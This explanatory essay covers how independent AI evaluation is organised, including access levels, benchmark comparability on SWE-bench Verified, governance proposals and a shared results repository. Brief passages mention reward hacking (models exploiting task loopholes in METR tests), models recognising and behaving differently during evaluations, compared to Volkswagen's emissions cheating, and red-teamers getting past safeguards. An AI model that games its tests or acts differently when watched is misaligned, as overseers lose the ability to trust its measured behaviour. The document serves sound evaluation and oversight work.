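# How independent AI evaluation is organised: shared platforms and governance bodies

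## What third-party AI evaluation is and two ways to organise it

In third-party AI evaluation, an organisation separate from the developer tests an AI model or the developer's practices. Governments, insurers and business customers want this because they must make decisions about systems they cannot inspect, and because a company that tests its own product has an interest in a good result. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make them.

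The word "evaluation" covers several activities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models and systems, or of the organisations operating them. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide that nine countries and the European Union produced for outside evaluators, uses "evaluation" to mean a single set of tasks. Many people instead call that a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole exercise.

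In red-teaming, testers play the attacker and, without a fixed list of tasks, look for a way to make the model do what its safeguards should prevent. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts found one attack pattern that drew forbidden hacking advice across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). In a review of a company's practices, the evaluator reads records, interviews staff and checks whether the company does what it claims to do. Such a review can be limited to one set of experiments. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make it by retraining it. Few organisations outside the big laboratories could have repeated those experiments, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its methods and evidence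 instead, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

A benchmark score depends heavily on choices the evaluator makes. A model is tested inside a harness, the software that sets its tools, prompts, limits and number of attempts. In one of the UK institute's hacking tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. The non-profit evaluator METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in human working time. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, which fell to about 6 after human reviewers threw out the successes in which the model had exploited loopholes in the tasks. OpenAI cites both cases to argue that evaluators should report their harness and checks along with the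 score. People also argue over who does the testing, because an evaluator with a stake in the result has many ways to influence it.

### First, second and third party

A developer that tests its own model carries out first-party evaluation. If it hires an outside firm, that firm can have four different labels for the same job, depending on the paper. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) defines a third-party audit as one by an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose, and a second-party audit as one by a contractual counterparty, such as a public agency checking a product it is buying. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes a consulting firm with a contract from the developer as second party, and only organisations without any such contract as third party. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the hired auditor "external" and keeps "third-party" for regulators,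 journalists and non-profits that the company did not hire. *AI auditing* (2024) calls anyone with a contract "internal".

The dispute over terms reflects a real trade-off, because a contract with the developer usually gives evaluators access but also makes them dependent on the developer. According to *AI auditing*, auditors with no formal connection to the company typically struggle to get the information they need for a thorough investigation. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) describes a spectrum from first-party evaluation, with deep access, to third-party evaluation, with the greatest independence. It places the UK institute, a government body, in the middle as a second party. The companies use "third party" broadly, and OpenAI applies it to assessors it offers to pay. This broad sense, which covers any outside organisation whether hired or not, is more practical for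 comparing institutions, but it does not indicate how an evaluator is funded, which has to be checked separately.

Calls for outside audits of AI go back several years, and *Outsider Oversight* is an early example. On 28 October 2024, researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton held an online workshop on the subject with the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), many of the speakers wanted legal and technical protection for evaluators, often called "safe harbor", and standard procedures with a shared vocabulary. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads Humane Intelligence, criticised a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, who had come to AI from software security, said that when a flaw in a model also affects every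 business that has built on it, nobody has settled whom the finder should tell.

Two years later, self-assessment is still the norm. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 provisions, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions fall into both groups because they let the developer choose. The independent checks are concentrated in financial supervision and data protection, fields that had outside auditors long before language models became a concern. Practice has moved faster in the United States, where in September 2026 California passed SB 813, a law for state approval of evaluation organisations, and Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

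### Platforms and governance bodies

There are roughly two ways to make outside evaluation more than a series of one-off projects. One is to build an evaluation platform, meaning shared tools, test sets, rankings or stores of results that many parties use to evaluate models. Inspect and Moonshot are simple examples. These software packages include many public benchmarks and handle the tedious parts of a test, such as querying the model and logging its answers. A platform is meant to make evaluation easier to do and to scale, so that a small university group can run the same test as a large company and a reader can find the result beside those of other models.

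The other way is to set up a governance body, an organisation with rules, members or legal powers that decides who may evaluate, by what method, or what conclusions a result can support. Engineering education has long had one in ABET, an American non-profit that accredits university degree programmes using published criteria, expert reviewers, periodic reassessment and a formal appeals process. In AI, a governance body is meant to provide credibility and uniform standards, so that readers who know nothing about an evaluator still have grounds to believe its report.

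A shared platform or a governance body can do its own job well and still leave the other's undone. A popular platform can efficiently spread a bad test, and a governance body can approve careful evaluators whose method does not measure what it should. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) stresses that competence in using a method is no evidence that the method is valid.

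The distinction between shared platforms and governance bodies is useful for analysis, but few real institutions fit only one category. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government standards agency, has launched a programme that evaluates models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme is a shared testing service run by a public authority. Running a platform also involves governance, whether or not its operators intend it, because someone has to decide which tests to include and how the software scores them.

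*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes design authority, the power to decide what an evaluation tests and how, from infrastructure authority, control of the computers, data, funding and model access that the evaluation runs on. The study covers twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, in which groups with design authority alone never reached more than partial independence. The sample is small, and the researchers who devised the coding scheme also applied it, using public documents. Still, the finding gives some reason to doubt that opening a platform to everyone is enough to make every user an independent evaluator.

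### Six functions that someone has to perform

Any arrangement for evaluating AI has to assign six functions: choosing the tests, running them, obtaining access to the model, paying, publishing the results, and checking the evaluators. Frontier companies currently hold most of these functions. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the companies largely control what gets assessed, who conducts the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret it.

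The organisation that chooses the tests decides what the evaluation measures, but a different organisation may run them, and whoever does so sets the harness and the budget.

Access has four broad levels:

- **Public interface.** The evaluator has what any customer has. Safeguards may hide what the model can do, limits on use may make the sample too small, and the evaluator cannot warn anyone before release.
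- **Unreleased model.** The evaluator can find a problem while the developer still has time to fix it. The developer can also supply a version without safeguards, so that refusals do not pass for inability.
- **Model internals.** The evaluator can inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training has set) and its intermediate calculations, and perhaps retrain it.
- **Company records.** These include internal test results, details of training, incident logs and interviews with staff.

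These kinds of access do not quite form a sequence, since an evaluator may read company records without having access to the model's internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats model access, information and time as separate dimensions, then combines the first two into three levels. AL1 is black-box access (the evaluator sends questions and reads answers) with minimal information about the model. AL2 adds a partial view of the internals (grey-box) and substantial information. AL3 gives full access to the internals (white-box) and comprehensive information. The boundaries are still loose. This scheme sometimes includes a model's written-out reasoning in black-box access, whereas Brundage and colleagues list it under grey-box.

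The length of an evaluator's access matters as much as its depth. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The companies have reasons for caution. An evaluator with grey-box access can work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to words, and one that works for several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge between them. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and temporary accounts would probably contain these risks. Other industries manage with similar measures, though some of the cryptographic tools that would help most are still too slow for large models.

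Paying evaluators can create a conflict of interest, a situation in which an evaluator stands to gain or lose from a particular result. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and never makes payment depend on the findings. This removes the direct incentive to report favourable results, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract may still be reluctant to displease the company. Owning shares in the company also creates a conflict, and friendships may too, since evaluators and company staff often belong to the same circles.

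A company's control over evaluators is easiest to see in its written terms on publishing. Contract excerpts released by OpenAI require an evaluator to get written approval before any publication, and they class the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI describes the approval step as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts do not limit its grounds for refusing.

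Checking the evaluators is the least developed function of the six. Accreditation is formal recognition by an outside body that an evaluator is competent and impartial. Kalkar and colleagues write that it has to come from outside because an evaluator cannot credibly certify its own staff or methods. They would also limit each approval to a category of work, so that an organisation approved to assess AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically be approved to assess hacking ability. They report that, as of November 2026, neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting AI evaluators existed.

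### An invented example

Suppose a company called Alder is about to release a model and claims that its safeguards stop the model from helping anyone break into computer networks. A university group first tests the model through an open platform, giving it one attempt at each of 200 public break-in exercises on practice machines. The model solves 62, or 31%. Alder then hires Beacon, an evaluator that a public authority has approved for security work. Beacon writes 80 new exercises and gives a version of the model without safeguards ten attempts at each. That version solves 44, or 55%. Beacon's staff also get past the safeguards on the other version in two days, and find from Alder's records that its misuse monitoring leaves out one group of business customers.

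| Function | Open platform | Approved evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tests | The platform's volunteers wrote the exercises; the university group selected them | Beacon writes the exercises and keeps them secret |
| Running them | The university group, with the platform's standard harness | Beacon, with a harness it builds for this model |
| Obtaining access | Alder lends the group a key to the unreleased model | Alder supplies the unreleased model, with and without safeguards, and its monitoring records |
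| Paying | A research grant | Alder, for a fixed fee |
| Publishing | The group posts the score and full logs | Beacon publishes a report after Alder has removed confidential material |
| Checking the evaluators | Anyone who cares to rerun the test | The public authority, which inspects a sample of Beacon's files each year |

The platform's result shows that this model, with this harness and a single attempt, solves about three in ten exercises of this sort. If the 200 exercises are a fair sample, the true rate is probably between 25% and 37%. Readers can compare the score with those of other models that took the same test and, once the model is public, can try to repeat it. But the score is weak evidence about Alder's claim. Nobody tried to defeat the safeguards, and the model may have failed some exercises only because it refused them. The public exercises may also have been in its training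 data. If Alder's own engineers had run the test on the same platform, the same score would have been a first-party result.

Beacon's report addresses the claim directly and contradicts it. The 55% result does not show that the university group made a mistake, since the exercises, the number of attempts and the version of the model were all different. The reader cannot verify Beacon's findings because the exercises and records are secret. The reader has to trust Beacon, which Alder chose and paid, and the authority that approved it, and has to assume that Alder removed only genuine secrets from the report. The finding also applies to only one version of the model. If Alder ships an update a month later, somebody has to negotiate access and pay for the work again, while the university group can rerun its 200 exercises in an afternoon.

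## SWE-bench Verified and the argument that evaluation needs governance

Developers still run most of the benchmarks they cite. SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, shows how badly this can muddle comparisons even when everyone acts in good faith. Each of its 500 tasks is a real problem from an open-source Python project. The model receives a written description of the problem and the project's code from before a human fixed it, then edits the code. The harness then runs tests that the model has not seen. To complete the task, the model's edits must make the tests that failed because of the problem pass, without breaking any that already passed. The score is the percentage of tasks completed.

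OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having professional programmers remove unclear or unfairly tested tasks from an older, larger collection. Model announcements soon regularly included scores on the benchmark, and readers compared them to see which company was ahead.

### Different conditions under one name

Anthropic changed its method with nearly every release. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 tasks and gave the model a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4 it used all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and switched off reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI changed its method less, but from o3-mini onwards it used a subset of 477 tasks, so its scores were never directly comparable with Anthropic's. Google gave few details for Gemini 2.5 and published a separate document on its methods for later models.

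| Model | Tasks | Trials averaged | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 477 | 4 | One attempt per task in each trial |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | 5 | Apparently the Claude 4 setup, with reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | 25 | Reasoning on |
| Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7 | 500 | 5 | Maximum reasoning effort |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | 10 | Command line, file tool and a tool for submitting the answer |

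When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it published a table of SWE-bench Verified scores for several models. Only two of them, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, had been tested under matching conditions.

Companies can do this without meaning to mislead anyone, because the last weeks before a launch are hectic. Suppose a team plans ten trials and a computing fault spoils three. Everyone else is ready to release the model, so the team reports an average over five trials.

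Some changes in method alter what a score means. On AIME, an American school mathematics competition, OpenAI had o1 answer each question 64 times and scored the most common answer. For o3 it used 8 answers, and by GPT-5 it had apparently dropped the vote and given the model tools. Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time and its wrong answers are all the same. Its average score on single attempts is 60%. With no change in the model, a vote among 8 answers, with ties broken at random, is right about 71% of the time, and a vote among 64 about 95%. OpenAI did warn readers against directly comparing AIME scores obtained with and without tools.

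Seemingly trivial details can also affect scores. In an early call for a more mature science of evaluation, Apollo Research cited a 2023 finding that slight changes in prompt format moved the scores of some open-source models by up to 76 percentage points. Those models were much weaker than today's, so the finding is a reason for caution, not an estimate of the effect on current systems.

### What more trials can fix

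OpenAI left out 23 tasks that would not run on its own systems. If a model passes 80% of the other 477, it completes 381.6 tasks in an average trial. Had it failed all 23 omitted tasks, its score on the full benchmark would be 76.3%, and had it passed them all, 80.9%. In general:

full score = 0.954 × reported score + 0.046 × score on the omitted tasks

Neither extreme is likely. If the omitted tasks were about as hard for the model as the rest, its full score would still be 80%. If it could solve only half of them, its score would be 78.6%. But readers don't know how it would have done on those tasks, and rival models are often only a point or two apart, so a competitor that scored 79% on all 500 tasks might be ahead or behind. The same calculation for Anthropic's 489 tasks gives a narrower range, from 78.2% to 80.4%.

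Running more trials solves a different problem, which is that a model does not give the same answer every time, so the result of a single trial is partly luck. If a model always completes 350 of the 500 tasks, never completes 50, and has an even chance on each of the other 100, its expected score is 80%, and its score typically varies by about one percentage point (one standard deviation) between trials. Averaging divides this variation by the square root of the number of trials, reducing it to 0.5 points with 4 trials, about 0.3 with 10 and 0.2 with 25.

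So Anthropic's 25 trials for Opus 4.6 gave a more precise figure than OpenAI's 4 for o3-mini, but only for the tasks and tools in that test. More trials on OpenAI's 477 tasks would not show how o3-mini would do on the other 23, or on programming problems outside the benchmark. If the 500 tasks were a random sample of programming problems, sampling alone would leave an uncertainty of about 1.5 points for the imaginary model, however many trials its developer ran.

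### Having a third party run every published benchmark

One remedy, proposed in May 2026, is for outside evaluators to run benchmarks instead of the developers. A company would give an evaluator access to a new model at least a week before release and say which benchmarks it wanted. The evaluator would run them by a standard method and commit to publishing the results on launch day. Ideally there would be several evaluators, each specialising in an area such as coding or biosecurity. They would be non-profits funded by companies, governments and donors, so that no single funder could shut one down, and the companies would have no seats on their boards. Until such organisations exist, the companies could agree on shared methods and sign a joint report of the results, including those for older models.

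A week is probably enough for this kind of work. Running 500 tasks 25 times each takes 12,500 attempts. If each attempt took half an hour, an evaluator could finish within the week by running about 40 at once. Red-teaming is harder to speed up because it depends on human ingenuity.

The arrangement would remove the differences in the table above. It would also make it harder for a company to use a cruder trick, running different benchmarks on different models. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying of Meta's published Llama 4 results that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". An evaluator that receives one model can run every test on that model. It would still have to confirm that the company later released the same one, which is not easy to do from outside.

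Companies would still choose the benchmarks, which is one of the most important functions, so a company could avoid any test on which its model does badly. A compulsory core list of benchmarks would prevent this, but someone would need the authority to draw it up.

#### The problem of company harnesses

A uniform method may be unfair to some models. Developers increasingly train a model to work with particular tools, and customers often use it with those tools. A score from a harness the model wasn't trained to use may then understate how well the model performs for customers.

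Official guidance does not require identical conditions either. NAAIMES, the international network of government institutes, leaves the design of harnesses for agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) largely to other documents. Its guide for automated tests in general explains how to adjust prompts, settings and scoring methods to measure a model's capabilities fairly, and tells evaluators to record what they used, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*. An evaluator who follows this advice may well choose to test two models under different conditions.

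The May proposal deals with this by having the evaluator run both the standard setup and the company's own, and publish both scores. That seems the best available answer. Companies will advertise the higher score, but the gap between the two is useful. It may mean that the company's tools help, or that the company has tailored them to the benchmark, a suspicion that Branford and Kraft report about SWE-bench. An evaluator could find out which by trying the same tools on new tasks of the same kind, where an advantage that came from tailoring would disappear.

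#### Euro NCAP and the incentive to join

The precedent for this is Euro NCAP, a European programme that has crash-tested new cars and published safety ratings since 1997. Carmakers do not have to cooperate. At first they attacked the programme and claimed that its tests were too severe for any car to achieve the top rating, but a Volvo did so five months later. Manufacturers now take part because good ratings sell cars. Euro NCAP has revised its tests many times and marks ratings from different periods as not comparable, which is rarely done for AI scores.

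Cars are easier to test in some respects. Every car can hit the same barrier, whereas a language model can do very little until someone has built a harness around it. A tester can also buy a car and crash it without the maker's consent. Outside organisations such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis already do something similar with models once they are on sale. But people most often cite the scores that companies publish at launch, and an evaluator needs the company's cooperation to produce those.

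The first company to agree to outside testing could present itself as the transparent one, which might make every rival's refusal look suspicious. But going first is also risky. Suppose the company's model completes 82% of the tasks with its own tools and 77% with the standard ones, while a rival reports 80% from its own test. If the press reports the standard score, the company that accepted outside testing looks worse than the one that refused. Large customers could make companies more willing to agree by refusing to sign contracts for models that no third party has tested. Many of these customers already run their own tests, so a shared result would save them work. Governments, as buyers, could make the same demand without passing new AI regulation.

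### Whoever designs the test decides what counts

Running a benchmark in a perfectly standardised way does not settle whether it deserves the attention it gets. Epoch AI, a natural candidate for neutral evaluator, was at the centre of the best-known dispute about the ownership of a test. It had hired mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, and OpenAI had paid for the work. In December 2024 OpenAI advertised its o3 model partly by citing its FrontierMath score. Branford and Kraft report that the two organisations had agreed to keep the funding secret until o3's release, and that OpenAI promised only verbally not to train the model on the problems. They conclude that such conduct "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". This goes further than the facts they give, which include no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. The case does show that an independent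 organisation with expert authors can still produce a score that outsiders have no good way to trust.

A more common weakness is that nobody has established what a benchmark measures. A reasoning test has what psychologists call construct validity if it measures reasoning and not some easier skill that happens to produce right answers. To establish this, the designer has to define the ability for a particular purpose, build the test to fit the definition, and check that the scores follow the expected patterns. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, in which more than half rested on a contested definition or on none. A little under half came with no justification or evidence that they measured what they were meant to. SWE-bench Verified does comparatively well here because its tasks are real repairs, but repairing a known fault in a Python library is only part of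 a programmer's job.

The danger grows when other people rely on a test for purposes its designers may not have had in mind. RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for offensive language, uses an automatic scoring service called Perspective. Branford and Kraft describe how this combination became the accepted measure of toxicity, despite known biases, and part of larger sets of tests used to assess whether a model is responsible. In this way, people can come to treat a score as the definition of what it measures. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges the same effect in safety claims. When the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on "a set of evals someone built".

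Branford and Kraft think that this does harm beyond bad measurement. They borrow the idea of structural injustice from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, in which many people follow normal and individually defensible practices that together keep some groups at a disadvantage. Good scores bring prestige, citations and trust. As competitive models become more expensive, those rewards go increasingly to a few rich laboratories, whose priorities then shape the next round of tests. Smaller groups have little say, as do users whose languages or circumstances the tests ignore. The description of the incentives is convincing, but it is less clear that benchmarks cause this concentration, since the cost of computing power would concentrate the field even without them.

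#### Tests in place of standards

*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) gives the most developed version of the argument about power. It uses a definition from the US standards agency NIST, in which a technical standard is an agreed way of carrying out a technical process that experts have developed and a recognised body has usually approved. The International Organization for Standardization, for instance, has procedures for voting, balancing different interests and handling objections, and people accept its standards partly because of these procedures.

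In most industries, experts first agree on a standard and then evaluate products against it. Abdu and Jacobs argue that this order is reversed in AI. A company or research group publishes a test, often without consulting anyone outside, and policymakers come to treat the result as if it reflected an agreed standard. The people who wrote the test then appear to be authorities on its subject, even when that subject is child safety or election misinformation and their expertise is in machine learning. Because there are many tests and little agreement about which one suits which purpose, a company can choose the ones on which it scores well.

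Their evidence is mainly public statements, some of which need a good deal of interpretation. They quote testimony to the US Senate in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared AI with cars and aeroplanes, said the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and called for funding for measurement. They read this as a case for delaying regulation, but the passage they quote does not ask for delay. Their broader point does not depend on motives, though, because people can give a test more authority than it has earned even when its designers are modest about it.

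Abdu and Jacobs argue that making evaluations more like standards would not be enough on its own, since it could lend more authority to the same hidden choices. Industry has often dominated ordinary standard-setting too. Large companies have pushed for complicated standards that smaller competitors could not afford to meet, and since about the 1980s groups of private firms have set standards among themselves to avoid slower negotiations with everyone else. Abdu and Jacobs want agreement on goals to come before the tests, with a role for experts in the harm in question and for the people the system affects.

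The obvious difficulty with governing evaluation is that benchmarks can go out of date quickly. OpenAI helped to launch SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and had retired it by May 2026 because it concluded that the benchmark no longer measured programming ability meaningfully. A committee that took three years to agree on a coding benchmark would have finished after models had become too capable for it. A sensible division would be to deliberate slowly about what must be measured and how much risk is acceptable, and to let technical people replace individual tests quickly.

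### When the industry adapts to its tests

Benchmarks also become less useful over time, and better design cannot fully prevent this. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco start from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation about monetary policy: once people know how others will judge them, they work towards the measure and neglect what it was meant to track. For example, schools teach to the test, and programmers whose managers count lines of code write long programs.

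Gasser and colleagues again take their main example from the car industry. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that Volkswagen had been cheating on emissions tests, using software its engineers had written to detect a test and change how the engine ran until the test ended. A developer could similarly make a model behave differently during an evaluation. They add that a model may do this without instruction, since there is direct evidence that frontier models can recognise evaluations, and training may reward behaviour that suits the test.

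They overstate how this happens when they write that models learn from an evaluation while it is under way and adapt immediately. Normally a model's weights do not change during a test. The adaptation comes through the developer, who trains on similar tasks, keeps the versions that score well, or lets test questions slip into the training data, as OpenAI disclosed for several benchmarks in its GPT-4 technical report. This matters for governance because an evaluator can investigate the developer's people and decisions.

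The Volkswagen example complicates the Euro NCAP one, because a single standard method makes results comparable but also gives every developer the same fixed target. Keeping the questions secret can reduce this problem. Romero, Orallo and colleagues' *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest*, an issue of a monthly newsletter, describes a game-theoretic model in which an evaluator draws at random from private benchmarks. Developers who cannot predict the test then do best by improving their models overall. However, outsiders have to trust whoever keeps the questions.

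Gasser and colleagues propose an oversight body whose main job would be to evaluate the evaluations. It would watch for signs that a test is losing its usefulness, such as a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, a shrinking spread among the best models, or rising scores without matching improvement in real use. Every major evaluation framework would have a sunset clause, under which it lapses unless someone shows that it still works. The body would use several measures that are in tension with each other, because a single combined score hides cases where a model becomes more capable and less safe at the same time.

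The Hubble Space Telescope shows why they think this is a separate job. After its launch in 1990, its pictures were blurred because the main mirror was very slightly the wrong shape. The mirror had passed inspection, but the instruments NASA's contractor used were inaccurate, and nobody had made an effective independent check.

OpenAI made the decision to retire SWE-bench Verified, although it had helped to make the benchmark and its own models competed on it. It published its reasons, and nothing suggests that they were bad. Still, a company in that position has an interest in when a benchmark is retired, particularly if a rival has just taken the lead. An outside body could make the decision with less suspicion, but it would need evidence about how models behave in ordinary use, which is scarce. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 NIST report which found that monitoring after release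 was underdeveloped and lacked even a common vocabulary. Without that evidence, an evaluator who sees that scores have stopped separating the models can only guess whether those scores ever predicted much about ordinary use.

### The burden of proof

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence reject the assumption behind all these arguments, that more trustworthy evaluation would be a good thing. They think outside evaluation itself does harm, and their main objection is that it puts the burden of proof on outsiders. In 2023 leading AI researchers warned publicly that AI might cause human extinction, and experts still disagree widely about how likely that is and how to prevent it. Given this, the campaigners argue, a company should have to show that its research programme is safe before continuing it. Evaluation regimes instead let the company keep building and releasing models until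 someone outside shows that a particular one is dangerous.

They add that an evaluation achieves little unless a bad result has consequences, and they know of no model that an outside evaluation has stopped, delayed or restricted. The work also absorbs money and talented people who might otherwise press for binding rules, and a reassuring report can make politicians complacent. Evaluators depend on the companies for access, and some are reluctant to criticise them in public for fear of losing it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds that even the independence rules that a group of evaluators wrote for themselves cannot deal with the pressure created by the prospect of future access.

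Defenders of evaluation reply that it is hard to pass a law that nobody knows how to enforce. If legislators can point to organisations that already test for dangerous capabilities, they only have to make the tests compulsory and attach consequences. Defenders also say that evaluators' work has helped to pass existing laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Critics would answer that a law can mention evaluation and still leave the developer free to release the model.

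A further reply is that the public already carries the burden of proof. In countries such as the United States and Britain, an activity is generally lawful until the legislature restricts it, so anyone who wants restrictions has to make the case, and evaluations provide evidence for it. US drug regulation developed this way. For a long time companies could sell whatever they liked, and regulation grew in stages. In 1962, after a public outcry over a disaster, Congress required manufacturers to prove that a drug was safe and effective before selling it. Earlier, weaker rules had created an agency that could take on the task.

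The drug example suggests that the campaigners object to the default rule for releasing models, not to measurement. The same test could be used under a rule that lets a model go on sale unless an evaluator finds a problem, or under one that keeps it off the market until the evaluator is satisfied. Under the second rule, the developer has to prove that the model is safe, and evaluators become more important. It is still disputed whether any evidence could satisfy them. A drug trial can show with reasonable confidence that a medicine is safe enough, but the UK institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot establish that an AI system is safe. If that is true of every evaluator, requiring proof of safety amounts to a ban for now. The campaigners would welcome a ban. Many defenders of evaluation would be sympathetic but think it politically unachievable, and prefer to prepare for the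 regulation they expect.

The claim that evaluation crowds out better work is harder to settle because it depends on what the funders and researchers would have done instead. Neither side has produced much evidence about that.

### An attempt to agree on good practice

If tests lack authority because nobody agreed on them, one response is to seek agreement among experts. The Evals-Consensus initiative tried this in 2026 using the Delphi method, which is designed to find where experts agree without letting the most senior or loudest people dominate. Participants typically answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again, over several rounds. The organisers registered their procedure in advance so they could not adjust it later to suit the results. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reported that they sought people from governance, policy,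 academia, industry and evaluation practice, and encouraged its readers to put themselves forward.

Evals-Consensus also held a public consultation, and by June it had issued its first guidance. Romero and colleagues report that the guidance recommends shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations, and that individuals and organisations around the world signed a statement in support. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which contains a systematic review meant to inform a Delphi study of this kind, makes specific recommendations. It recommends that evaluators release the code and settings others need to repeat a test, or explain why they cannot. If they keep some material secret, they should store it securely and track versions so that an auditor can examine it later.

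This provides some of the deliberation that Abdu and Jacobs find missing, but less than they ask for. Most participants had a professional interest in evaluation, and people who volunteer for such an exercise probably care more about good practice than those who do not. It is also easier to agree on how to document a test than on which harms to test for. The guidance is voluntary, and a company that ignores it risks only some embarrassment. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian government's innovation department, is similarly cautious. It sets out general principles for reporting but accepts that companies, government agencies and independent researchers will disclose different amounts.

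Better documentation would have helped readers of SWE-bench Verified scores, but it would not have made the scores comparable. OpenAI stated that it used 477 tasks, and Anthropic stated that it used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Readers also needed the result for each task, which Romero and colleagues think the field should publish. The two sets must share at least 466 tasks, so anyone with both companies' results for each task could have recalculated the scores on the shared tasks alone. This would have removed the effect of the missing tasks, though the models' tools would still have differed.

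## Every Eval Ever: a shared repository of evaluation results

Every Eval Ever is a public repository where, since February 2026, anyone has been able to enter AI evaluation results in a standard form, including task-by-task results if the evaluator has them. It is a project of the EvalEval Coalition, a group of more than 500 people hosted by Hugging Face (the company behind the main website for sharing AI models and datasets), the University of Edinburgh and the research group EleutherAI. The idea came from a workshop at a machine learning conference in 2024, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. By May 2026 the repository held about 230,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

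Every Eval Ever collects the results of tests that someone has already paid for, so that they don't go to waste. It does not run tests itself. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Every Eval Ever* that rerunning everything in the repository would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, depending on the price of the models, and they consider the low figure unrealistic. Even the high figure assumes short questions and single runs, so the real cost would be much greater.

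### From an announcement to a record

The standard form is a schema, a list of fields with rules for what each may contain. A record includes who produced the result, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the settings they used, and the score. It also includes how to interpret the score, because 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a coding test. An optional second file contains the model's answer to every question.

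About 150 researchers commented on the design. A field was included only if someone was already reporting it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and others could be expected to supply it in future. Few fields are required, because requiring more would have excluded most existing results.

Suppose Alder, the invented company from earlier, announces that its new model scored 86% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions, and a volunteer copies the figure into a record. The repository also has a real result on the same questions from the company Writer, which tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking.

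| | Alder's announcement | Writer's test of Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | The developer | A third party |
| Source of the figure | A launch post | Writer's own run on 18 April 2026 |
| Harness | Unknown | Writer's own, version 0.3.0 |
| Software serving the model | Unknown | SGLang |
| Metric | Accuracy, higher is better | Accuracy, higher is better |
| Score | 0.86 | 0.843 |

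A reader can now see that the two scores differ by only three correct answers (170 against 167), and that nobody outside Alder knows which harness produced the higher one.

To add the record, the volunteer submits it as a proposed change to the repository. A program checks that the required fields are present, that each contains the right type of data and that any files the record refers to exist. It warns about likely duplicates but does not reject them. A maintainer then reviews and accepts the submission, after which nobody can alter the score. If the volunteer made a copying error, a new record supersedes the old one, which stays in the repository with a pointer to the correction. If a developer objects to the way an outsider tested its model, the maintainers mark the record as disputed and invite the developer to submit its own result, without deciding who is right.

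None of these checks would reveal whether Alder had made up its 86%. The program checks the format of a record, and an invented score can be formatted correctly. A file of individual answers would make fraud harder, because a sceptic could rerun some of the questions, but Alder does not have to provide one. The coalition also gives a "verified" checkmark to results submitted through an organisation's own Hugging Face account. EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark* explains that this tells readers the numbers come straight from the source. The checkmark helps guard against impostors, but an organisation could still receive one for results it invented.

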